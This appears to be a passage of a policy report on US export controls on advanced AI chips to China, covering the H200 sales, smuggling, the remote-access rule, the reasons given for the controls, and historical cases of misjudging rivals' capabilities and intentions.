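On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them and some chipmaking equipment. It also restricted some of the help Americans could give, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia then developed the H800, a chip that complied with the limits, and DeepSeek used it for the models that made it famous, according to Jin and colleagues.

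Commerce tightened the limits a year later, in 2023, to stop Beijing from buying or making chips "critical for military advantage", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The new rules also covered Chinese companies' purchases outside China. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes several rules issued around the change of administration, including more restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment in December 2024. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to meet the earlier limits.

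The Biden administration's last major rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Until recently the controls covered selling chips but largely not renting them out, so a Chinese company could train a model on banned chips in a Malaysian data center. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence if they know that a data center, anywhere in the world, will supply "significant" computing to companies based in China or in other countries under US arms embargoes. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those online shops use, and tightened checks on chips that foreign factories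 make for Chinese designers.

Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800, so a data center can supply Chinese customers with roughly 760 H200s before it needs a licence. Data centers that share work over a network count as one. Those that already supply more than the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so the rule has probably not yet reduced China's compute by much.

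### The H200 and Beijing's own limits

While Washington was tightening some controls, it relaxed another. President Trump cleared the sale of the H200 to China in December 2025, and Commerce set out the terms in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January. Instead of presuming that it would refuse a licence, Commerce now judges each application for chips that score below 21,000 on the same measure. The seller must certify that:

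- American customers will not wait longer for their own chips.
- Total shipments to China will not exceed half of the shipments to American customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips before export.
- The buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

A US tariff on the same class of chips took effect in parallel (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*, 2026).

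Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the general case for such sales to the Senate Banking Committee. He said in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology, as long as Americans get the most advanced chips first and can buy more of them than anyone else. On this view, selling China an older chip keeps its developers using Nvidia's software, takes orders away from Huawei and helps pay for the next American chip.

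Anthropic's head of national security had rejected the idea a year earlier. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) urged senators to block chips of the H200's class. He said the only "addiction" the Communist Party would tolerate was other countries' dependence on China. He thought relaxing the controls would come to look as foolish as admitting China to the World Trade Organization.

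Chhabra was right about Beijing's attitude, and this made the sales matter less than either side expected. In early July 2026 Beijing was reportedly preparing to allow limited purchases, which analysts saw as a way to ease the training bottleneck temporarily (Feng, 2026, *Game-changer?*). A few days later a Commerce official told Congress that shipments so far were "trivial", although about ten Chinese companies had approval to buy (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By late August the first chips had reached ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

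By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That is 30 times the compute Liang said DeepSeek had. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each. According to an earlier report, Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total. If these figures are right, that is at most a fifth of the million chips Washington was willing to sell (100,000 to each of ten companies).

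### Smuggling

Some chips reach China without permission. On 3 December, Huang told senators that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into the country (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. If a server with eight chips costs $300,000 to $500,000, those servers would contain 40,000 to 67,000 chips.

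The hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire 2026) reports that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, when it had no customers and no experience of running data centers. It ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. Because it was formally Singaporean, sellers could supply it without a licence. Huang testified that he did not believe at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

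Nobody has established how many chips went to China this way. McGuire also points out that Chinese companies' American subsidiaries can still buy AI chips inside the United States without a licence. But smugglers are clearly not meeting demand. AsiaOne reports that an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China by the end of October, three times its price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States still bars from China, cost more than 20 million yuan.

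### The reasons for the controls

Six reasons for the controls recur in the debate, and the assessment affects them differently:

| Reason | If China is not pursuing AGI |
|---|---|
| Keeping the lead to AGI | Weakens |
| Denying military uses | Stands |
| Limiting surveillance and repression | Stands, but the controls do little to achieve it |
| Holding down the number of AI systems China can run | Grows stronger, and so do the objections to it |
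| Protecting US industry | Grows stronger for AI and cloud companies, but not for chipmakers |
| Gaining leverage | Weakens for chips, stands for chipmaking equipment |

**The lead to AGI.** Chhabra called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor in the contest that the United States can control. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) makes the fuller case. It estimates that closing the remaining gaps in the controls and stopping distillation could give American models a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. That lead is worth less if the Chinese state is not trying to reach AGI first, but it still has some value because DeepSeek and Zhipu want AGI and the United States could use the extra months to slow down.

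This reason may matter more in Washington than the official texts suggest. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), and Treasury Secretary Bessent fears permanent subservience to a Chinese superintelligence.

The official case for the November rule is that China could use advanced models to develop weapons, spy on and disrupt computer networks, and spread disinformation. None of this requires AGI. Anthropic adds that China's army is already buying AI systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

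Paul Triolo, who opposes the controls, answered this argument in mid-2025 in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He wrote that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection to the army, and that no government would send sensitive military data to a foreign data center. The second point is persuasive about running models abroad but matters less for training them, because a company can train a model in Malaysia and the army can then run it in China. DeepSeek also publishes its models, so the army can use them even without any connection to the company.

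An army can also outbid civilian buyers. At October's price, 1,000 smuggled H200 servers would cost 6 billion yuan, or about 0.3% of China's official defence budget for 2025. So the controls are unlikely to keep the army from getting a few thousand chips. They do more to limit which models the army can run, by slowing the companies that train them.

Anthropic argues that authoritarian rule has always needed human enforcers and that powerful AI could remove this limit. It cites Chinese security agencies' use of facial recognition, biometric records and communications monitoring in Xinjiang. The assessment that China is not pursuing AGI does not reduce this concern, because a government can want AI for political control without wanting AGI.

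But ordinary surveillance does not take many chips. Suppose the state wanted a small model to read 2,000 tokens, or pieces of words, a day from each of a billion people, and that one H200 chip could read 10,000 tokens a second. This would take about 2,300 chips, fewer than one internet company has already imported. A model that needed 100 times as much computing power would take 230,000. The controls could therefore delay surveillance that depends on the most capable models, but not surveillance that small models can do.

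If Beijing's main goal is widespread AI adoption, chip export controls obstruct it by limiting how many AI systems China can run. Adoption across a country takes far more chips than a single laboratory needs. Suppose China wanted AI agents to work alongside 300 million employees, and one H200 could serve 50 of them at a time. It would need 6 million H200s, which is 300 times DeepSeek's compute. Anthropic warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and more widely. A shortage of chips makes this harder.

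The same facts can also support the view that the controls are harder to justify if China is not pursuing AGI. A chip shortage that slows adoption mostly hurts hospitals, offices and factories, but American officials have said the controls are meant to restrain China's military. Using them to slow adoption would confirm Beijing's complaint that Washington wants to contain China's economy. The controls are also less effective at slowing adoption than at slowing training, because training a model requires thousands of closely linked top-end chips and running one doesn't. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that the controls allow.

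Recursive self-improvement makes it less safe for Washington to restrict chips for training while freely selling chips for running models, a policy that would have been fairly safe a few years ago. A laboratory that automates its research has to run many AI researchers at once, and it can do that on chips bought to serve customers.

**US industry.** The terms of the H200 sales protect American buyers from shortages, which is worthwhile whatever China intends. Anthropic is concerned that if American chips meet demand inside China, Huawei can export its own chips to run cheap Chinese models abroad. This argument is stronger if foreign markets are Beijing's real aim. But American chipmakers lose sales under the controls, so the policy favours some American companies at the expense of others.

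**Leverage.** Anthropic expects a commanding lead to make Beijing more willing to cooperate, and Washington could offer chips in return for an agreement. But Beijing already turns away most H200s, so an offer of more would be worth little to it. If Chinese leaders don't want AGI, they also have less need for the chips that are best for training. Chhabra considers chipmaking equipment decisive leverage, and that case is stronger, because China wants to make its own chips but cannot yet build the most advanced machines for doing so. China has leverage too, and it answered earlier controls by banning exports of some critical minerals and rare earths, according to The Cairo Review.

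### How much the controls hold China back

The reasons above matter only if the controls work. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another study it cites estimates that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened the controls. Other estimates suggest it already has 7 to 9 times as much, so the gain from tightening may be modest, although the studies measure slightly different things.

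These numbers are rough. Chhabra told the Senate that the best American chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones and that production was probably about 100 times as large. Together, those figures imply that China produces 0.25% as much computing power. Five months later, Anthropic gave a share for Huawei that was 16 times as high. The estimates cover different years and companies, which may explain some of the gap. Either way, China produces only a small fraction of the computing power that the United States and its allies do.

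Critics of the controls point to their results. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, published by the Asia Society, argues that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington steadily tightened the controls. His figure for the current gap is at the low end of estimates. Anthropic accepts that Chinese developers have stayed close, and attributes this to talent, smuggled and rented chips, and distillation. Without the controls, the gap might have closed completely, so the narrowing does not show that they failed.

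The people who build Chinese models say they are short of compute. Anthropic reports that an executive at one Chinese cloud company said getting controlled American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect. Executives who want their government to approve imports have reason to exaggerate. The tripling of server prices is better evidence of a shortage, because the buyers are spending their own money.

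### Constraint or choice?

If China is short of chips, its present behaviour doesn't show what it would do with plenty of them. A government that cannot train the largest models may sensibly focus on applications and call that a strategy. Earlier periods don't offer a comparison either, because the first controls came less than two months before ChatGPT. China's leaders have never been free to buy the best chips while knowing what such models can do.

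The H200 decision is the closest thing to a test of whether China is racing to AGI. Beijing turned away most of the compute that Washington offered, which is evidence against a crash programme but is also consistent with preparing for a long contest without American technology.

Beijing's guidance on using the chips it admitted is harder to interpret. Officials reportedly told companies that they could buy H200s for training but should give priority to Chinese chips for running models. The H200's advantage over Chinese chips is greatest in training, so using it there makes sense under almost any strategy, although a government that cared only about adoption might have been expected to favor H200s for running models instead.

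The chip shortage is partly a choice by the Chinese state, but it constrains Chinese companies. They would buy far more chips if they could, and they have paid very high prices and gone through intermediaries to get them.

Several things could separate the two explanations further as Chinese factories produce more chips:

| What to watch | If only a shortage is stopping a race | If the leaders prefer adoption | By December 2026 |
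|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on importing American chips | Beijing lifts them when the need is urgent | It keeps them to help Chinese chipmakers | Mostly kept, with exceptions for training |
| Use of additional chips | Most go into training larger models | Most serve customers | Unclear, because companies do not publish the split |
| Allocation by the state | One or two laboratories get priority | Many companies and regions share the chips | No sign of concentration |

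The last row would be the most informative. Triolo worries that both governments could conclude that the race is down to one or two companies and then steer compute to them. In China, the planning agency that approves AI data centers could do this, and a project of that size would be hard to hide.

Washington could also learn more by selling China all the chips it wants and watching what happens, but this would be difficult to undo because the chips would keep working for years. The benefit is also likely to be small. American companies would earn little from permission to sell if Beijing is choosing not to import, and if Beijing would import everything on offer, that permission could remove the main constraint on a race. The case for relaxing the controls is strongest for chips that Chinese companies want and can buy but that would add little to training.

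### What the controls cost

If a lead in reaching AGI matters less, the costs of the controls need closer attention. Triolo puts the damage to the chip industry, including reduced research funding, at hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not show how he reached the figure. Some losses are well documented. Jin and colleagues note that the licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip led to a multibillion-dollar charge at the company for unsold stock.

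Beijing, rather than Washington, is now responsible for some of the lost sales. It is keeping out the H200s in Hong Kong, which would be worth around $22 billion at the price of a year earlier, about 2 million yuan for an eight-chip server. Nvidia is still selling weaker cards to China. Chinese companies ordered 3 million of them, with a combined list price of more than $35 billion.

Controls may also speed up the development of China's chip industry. Graylin says they clearly have, although he thinks Chinese alternatives remain one or two generations behind. Anthropic replies that Beijing began its large subsidies years before the controls and that there is little sign of China catching up. But Huawei's output can grow even as it falls relative to Nvidia's. If it fell from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's output while Nvidia's output rose to two and a half times its earlier level, Huawei would still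 produce a quarter more than before.

The controls probably gave Chinese companies their first strong reason to try domestic chips, since they could previously buy better ones from Nvidia. But repealing the controls now would not reverse this. Beijing has kept favouring Chinese chips even with H200s available from abroad, so much of the harm has already happened.

Scarcity may also have made Chinese models more efficient. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards methods that save compute, such as compressing models and running them more efficiently. The timing fits the controls, but the study cannot show that they caused the shift, and everyone had reason to save compute in those years. American laboratories can also use the methods that Chinese developers publish, and they have many more chips to use them on.

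The diplomatic harm is harder to measure. Triolo wrote that American policy had blocked, and would keep blocking, an international system for AI safety. He also feared that Beijing might move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips, if it believed American companies were close to AGI. That danger is smaller if China's leaders do not see AGI as decisive, though American talk of a race could change their minds.

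Events since then have only partly supported him. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the remote-access rule on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen two days later and discussed AI. The controls make negotiations harder but have not prevented them.

Triolo and Graylin both think the controls are too broad, but they have written together, so their views are not independent. Graylin would limit the controls to genuine military threats and weapons that could cause mass casualties. This fits the assessment in principle but is hard to apply to chips, because a hospital or an army can use the same H200. Washington can more easily distinguish by the number and type of chips. It could keep strict limits on large training clusters, including rented ones, and loosen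 them on weaker chips for running models. Automated research would eventually be a reason to tighten the controls again.

Chipmaking equipment deserves more attention than it gets in the argument over the H200. If Beijing keeps turning American chips away, China's compute will depend increasingly on chips from its own factories. Those factories cannot legally obtain extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. McGuire expects Congress to pass the MATCH Act by the end of the year. The act would extend the ban to all of ASML's immersion lithography machines, an older type. These machines also make chips for cars and phones, so a total ban would hurt many Chinese companies that have nothing to do with AI. ASML would also lose sales, and the Dutch government has more reason to accept that loss for military security than for a race to AGI that China may not have entered.

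## Should the United States plan against China's capabilities or its intentions?

Relaxing a US policy because China is not pursuing AGI means relying on a judgement about what China's leaders want. Military planners have long distrusted such judgements. Their maxim is to prepare for what a rival can do, because leaders can hide their intentions and change them quickly, while armies, factories and data centers take years to build. Applied strictly, this maxim implies that the United States should act as if China were racing to build AGI, whatever its leaders intend, because China has capable laboratories.

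Planning works better when it uses evidence about both China's capabilities and its intentions, and gives the most weight to evidence that a rival would find hard to fake. Intentions are uncertain, but planners who try to ignore them usually end up guessing at them anyway.

### Why intentions are hard to know

Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, makes the strongest theoretical case for the maxim. In the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), he argues that a great power can never be confident that another has peaceful intentions. By intentions he means plans to threaten or use force over the medium to long term. Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know these plans, and they can lie about them.

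Outsiders therefore have to rely on indirect clues, and Rosato finds all of them weak. A liberal political system does not guarantee peace, since in the First World War Germany fought four powers that he counts as fellow liberal states. A state that wants only security may still try to get it by eliminating its rivals. States rarely disarm enough to prove that their intentions are peaceful, and delegates to the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI chips pose the same difficulty because hospitals and armies can both use them. A state's behavior can also mislead, since aggressors have reason to look peaceful and other states sometimes have reason to look aggressive.

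Future intentions are even harder to know. New leaders take over, and existing ones change their minds when the balance of power or the available technology changes. This part of the argument matters most for AI, because an American breakthrough could make Beijing reconsider whether to pursue AGI.

Rosato concludes that the United States and China will compete intensely if China completes its rise. In a 2021 book, he argues that governments mistrusted each other even in periods famous for trust, such as the end of the Cold War. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues disputed Rosato's original argument in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015).

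Rosato asks whether governments can be confident about a rival's intentions, but policy seldom requires confidence. A government that sees a 20% chance that China is racing to build AGI should act differently from one that sees an 80% chance. Rosato's argument also applies better to plans for war than to plans to build something. A few people can keep a plan of attack secret, but building AGI takes many chips and engineers, which leave traces.

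### How precautions become threats

The main objection to planning against capabilities comes from Robert Jervis, who studied how governments misread one another. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) describes how many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever Britain intended.

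In the spiral model, one state arms as a precaution. Its rival sees a threat and arms too, which the first state takes as proof that it was right to worry. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) stresses that states can drive each other into competition this way even if they want only security.

The more strongly the United States and China react to each other's AI efforts, the more effort the United States ends up adding and the less advantage it gains. Suppose the United States adds 10 units of effort, and each country then answers any increase by the other with an increase half as large. China adds 5, the United States adds another 2.5, China adds 1.25, and so on. In total, the United States adds 13.3 units and China adds 6.7, so the American advantage grows by 6.7 instead of 10. If each country answers with nine-tenths of the other's increase, the United States adds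 about 53 units to gain an advantage of about 5, and if each matches the other in full, the increases never stop.

Jervis thinks statesmen make the spiral worse when they assume others know their own motives are peaceful. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told senators that the new NATO treaty was aimed only at aggressors. Any country that felt threatened by it, he said, should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." By that reasoning, a Soviet objection could only be evidence of guilt. An American official who treats Beijing's complaints about chip controls as proof of its ambitions makes the same mistake.

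Jervis recognized that some rivals do not act out of fear. British leaders in the 1930s had learned from the First World War to worry about spirals of mutual fear, so they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany that wanted security, but it was disastrous because Hitler wanted conquest.

### How governments judge their rivals in practice

The dispute would matter less if governments could read intentions well. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) uses more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how governments judge them. The cases are British views of Nazi Germany and the Carter and Reagan administrations' views of the Soviet Union.

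Theorists expected governments to focus most on costly signals, which are actions that use up resources a state cannot recover or severely limit what it can do later. Talk is weaker evidence, because a state with hostile plans can say the same things as a state without them. But leaders often relied on talk anyway. Neville Chamberlain and his colleagues drew conclusions from Hitler's private assurances, and even from his tone and mood. Meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev did much to change Reagan's view of the Soviet Union. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, never changed his mind about the Soviet Union, though he saw Gorbachev make one costly concession after another.

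Intelligence agencies, by contrast, inferred intentions from weapons because they had more data on weapons than on anything else. Yarhi-Milo found that this sometimes led American analysts to reason in a circle. They used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, then inferred Soviet intentions from those estimates.

Counting weapons was not always the cautious choice either. In April 1938 Britain's military chiefs estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. Hitler invaded Poland in September 1939. A leader who is willing to gamble can attack before his forces appear ready.

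Yarhi-Milo did not test whether these judgements were correct, and three cases cannot establish a general rule. Still, the findings give reason to worry that a president's impression of Xi may influence US policy more than what happens in Chinese data centers. In 2026, Trump met Xi three times and wrote that China shared his wish to leave AI as it was.

### Two threats that Americans overestimated

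The Allies had good reasons to fear a German atomic bomb. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission. According to HistoryNet, Germany was known to have started uranium research two years before the United States, and when the Allies damaged a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a key material for one type of reactor, Germany quickly rebuilt it. IEER's *Always the Target* says leading scientists joined the Manhattan Project because Germany had first-rate physicists who presumably understood what fission could do. One of those scientists, Joseph Rotblat, recalled that they always worried about Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues and never about Japan.

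But by the end of 1942 the Germans had decided that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, and they never built an industrial programme, according to the Nuclear Museum. The Allies learned this in November 1944, when a mission following the advancing armies captured German scientists' papers in Strasbourg. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* notes that this was eight months before the first American test. Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed, and the United States used the bomb against Japan, whose physicists nobody had worried about.

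The Allies knew that Germany had physicists, uranium and heavy water, but they wrongly assumed that it had decided to use them for a bomb. Starting the Manhattan Project was still reasonable, given what a Nazi bomb would have meant. The more serious failures were that the Allies took almost two years to learn that Germany had decided against building a bomb, and that by then the project no longer depended on its original purpose.

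The "missile gap" was a similar mistake about nuclear missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a top-secret memorandum, shows how widely American forecasts differed. In September 1961, a new estimate sharply reduced them all. The State Department's Office of the Historian has published it as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

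| Who estimated, and when | Soviet launchers in 1961 | Soviet launchers in 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | 50 | 250 |
| Joint estimate, late 1963 | – | 105–120 |

The CIA's forecast for 1961 was 6 to 15 times too high, judged by the new estimate. The last figure in the table, from a later document published by the Office of the Historian, falls within the range analysts predicted in September 1961. The analysts' forecasts improved once they had hard evidence, much of it from the first spy satellites.

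The September estimate attributed the small Soviet missile force mainly to a choice by Soviet leaders. The first Soviet missile worked but was cumbersome, so they probably decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better one, although they could have built more. Soviet propaganda had encouraged Americans to believe the force was large, so a country can fake its capabilities as well as its intentions.

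The estimators' interests mattered too. The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles built in response, gave the highest estimates, even after the new evidence arrived. Rendall and colleagues think the technology industry's warnings about China resemble earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

The United States built its missiles anyway and was soon far ahead. Many historians think this superiority was one of Nikita Khrushchev's reasons for putting missiles in Cuba in 1962.

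### Two programmes that the Soviet Union hid

The Soviet Moon programme is a better argument for watching capabilities. In October 1963, Khrushchev said his country had no current plans to send cosmonauts to the Moon. The following August, Soviet leaders secretly approved a landing. Their giant N1 rocket failed in all four launches between 1969 and 1972, and they then abandoned the project. Soviet officials denied for years that they had been racing, and some prominent Americans believed them. The government admitted this only in 1989.

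American intelligence was never fooled to the same extent, because satellites had photographed the N1 and its enormous launch pads. Nobody can test a rocket over 100 metres tall in secret. Anyone who judged the Soviet programme by its hardware rather than by misleading official statements would have been roughly right.

The dates also support the spiral model. In May 1961, President Kennedy announced the American goal of a Moon landing, more than three years before Soviet leaders decided to attempt one. The N1 began as a general-purpose heavy rocket, and Soviet leaders redirected it to the Moon when their aims changed.

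Satellites were much less help with biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that banned them and then greatly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and for years some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. The full scale of the programme became clear only after one of its senior scientists defected to Britain in 1989.

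The Soviet biological weapons program is the strongest evidence against hopeful readings of a rival's intentions. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, so the Soviet expansion was not a response to an American build-up, although Soviet officials may have believed that the Americans were cheating too. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, so the Soviet Union could sign it without giving anything up. Because a fermenter can make vaccines or anthrax, outsiders who could see the buildings could not tell what they were for.

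### What outsiders can see of Chinese AI

Some parts of an AI program are visible, like the Moon rocket, and others can be hidden, like the anthrax plant. Chips are the most visible part because they come from a few factories, and imports pass through customs and traders. Even so, estimates of Chinese chip production vary widely.

Large data centers are also hard to hide. A chip such as Nvidia's H200 draws about 700 watts, and perhaps twice that with its server and cooling. A cluster of 100,000 would need about 140 megawatts, as much as roughly 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines, although its power use would be too small to notice in national statistics, at about 0.004% of China's generating capacity. A state project spread over many smaller sites would be harder to spot, but slower connections between the sites would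 make training less efficient.

Outsiders can test released models directly, and Chinese companies publish the weights of many of theirs. A halt in publishing can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, and he correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI does not yet have the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

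The parts of an AI programme other than its chips could be hidden much as Biopreparat was. A company can keep its best model to itself for months. A new algorithm that multiplies what existing chips can achieve may fit in a few pages. Satellite images cannot show whether a data center is answering customers' questions, training a larger model or running thousands of automated AI researchers. A count of China's chips therefore limits how large a secret programme could be, but doesn't show whether one exists.

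### How quickly China could turn from adoption to AGI

Defenders of the maxim can reply that the chips' current use hardly matters if Beijing can quickly change it. Reassigning them may take only days, since the main drawback is that customers would lose their service. How much China would gain from reassigning them matters more.

Suppose China has a million advanced chips, with 200,000 doing research and 800,000 serving customers. If half of the chips serving customers are linked well enough for training, an emergency order would move those 400,000 to research, tripling the research total to 600,000. Under the square-root rule that fits Parrack's figures, research would go about 1.7 times as fast. If AI systems could do most of the research, the poorly linked chips would be useful too, and research using all million chips would go about 2.2 times as fast as before the order.

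The United States has seven to nine times as much compute as China. If it also used a fifth of its chips for research, it would already have 1.4 to 1.8 million chips doing research, more than China would have if it moved all its chips to research.

The comparison is less favorable for individual American companies. If Beijing pooled every chip in one laboratory, and four American companies shared the higher American total equally, each company would have 450,000 chips on research against China's one million. Each would also have 1.8 million chips serving customers, which it could move to research in response. The danger is that China's laboratory would have more research chips than any one of these companies during the months before anyone in the United States noticed.

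Jervis explains that a margin like this matters because a state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does instead of acting on the first ambiguous sign of danger. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could tolerate disturbances in Europe because it was an island, while Austria, with strong neighbours on all sides, felt it had to suppress them early. Americans had the same disagreement over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was far enough ahead to be safe even if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. Supporters replied, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

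The supporters won, and the United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952. The Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later, which suggests that the United States had time to wait. But the Soviet Union had begun its research before President Truman approved the American programme, so American restraint alone might not have prevented a Soviet bomb.

The United States leads China by a wide margin in compute but a narrow one in model capability. It can safely wait for clearer evidence about China if it could respond to a Chinese sprint toward AGI with more computing power, but not if a few months' lead would be decisive, as Bessent's view of superintelligence implies.

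### Why counting capabilities does not settle policy

No government plans against every capability. Japan has more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Europe. That is enough for 5,000 bombs at 8 kilograms each. American planners do not prepare for a Japanese nuclear attack because they trust their judgement of Japan's intentions.

Washington also considers intentions in its AI policy. Its chip deal with Qatar, for example, allows up to 100,000 advanced chips in data centers that American companies will not run. If planners considered only capabilities, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states would all count as actual or potential competitors in a race to AGI. Everyone excludes them because of their apparent intentions.

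Planners also cannot judge how much a precaution is worth from a rival's capabilities alone. Capabilities indicate how much harm the rival could do, while intentions affect how likely that harm is. Ignoring intentions amounts to assuming the harm is certain. That may be sensible for a precaution with few downsides, such as guarding model weights against theft, but it is a poor rule for one that is itself dangerous, such as a rush to build AGI.

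The maxim works badly when both sides follow it. A Chinese planner who looked only at capabilities would see a rival with several times as much compute. He would also see chip controls, a congressional commission that wants a Manhattan Project for AGI, and a White House strategy called "Winning the Race", which together could look like a hostile plan. He would have to advise Xi to race, and his American counterpart would then cite the result as proof that China had been racing all along. Preparing for a race could therefore cause the one that Rendall and colleagues warn of.

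Planners can also overlook the possibility of mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memo from 1903 about whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The writer recommended building after comparing what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but he never considered the case in which neither did.

How strongly China would react to American racing is uncertain. Liu Shengyu's post shows that at least one DeepSeek researcher feels pushed by American companies, while Beijing's refusal of most of the H200s suggests that American haste has not yet caused panic among China's leaders. American restraint would not guarantee Chinese restraint, as the biological weapons case shows. But that is a reason to keep checking on China, which strict followers of the maxim say is pointless.

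### Weighing evidence by what it would cost to fake

A middle position considers both capabilities and intentions. The United States would use China's capabilities to decide what it must be able to withstand, and evidence about China's aims to decide how fast to develop AI. The more a government secretly racing to build AGI would lose by producing a piece of evidence, the more weight the United States would give it.

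| Evidence that China is not racing | Cost to a secret racer of producing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches and plans about adoption | Almost none | Very low |
| One leader's private assurance to another | Almost none | Very low, though leaders tend to trust it |
| Publishing the weights of its best models | Rivals can test and copy them | Moderate |
| Turning away advanced foreign chips | Months of slower research | Moderate to high |
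| Spreading chips among many companies and regions | A weaker leading laboratory | High |
| Admitting inspectors to data centers | Probable discovery | Very high |

An action that would set back a racing government is better evidence of China's intentions than a speech. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking it equally likely that China is racing to AGI and that it is not. A speech about adoption changes little, because a racing government would be almost as likely to give it. If the chance of such a speech is 80% for a racer and 90% for a non-racer, the analyst's confidence that China is not racing rises from 50% to 53%. Turning away most of the H200s is stronger evidence, because a racer would be much less likely to do it. If the chance is 20% for a racer and 60% for a non-racer, confidence rises from 50% to 75%. These percentages are invented, and someone who thinks a patient racer would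 also protect its own chip industry would raise the 20%. With 40% instead, confidence rises only to 60%.

An expensive act is therefore informative only if a country racing to build AGI would lose more by it than a country that is not. A huge AI budget is expensive for any government, so it does not show whether a country wants AGI or wants AI in every factory.

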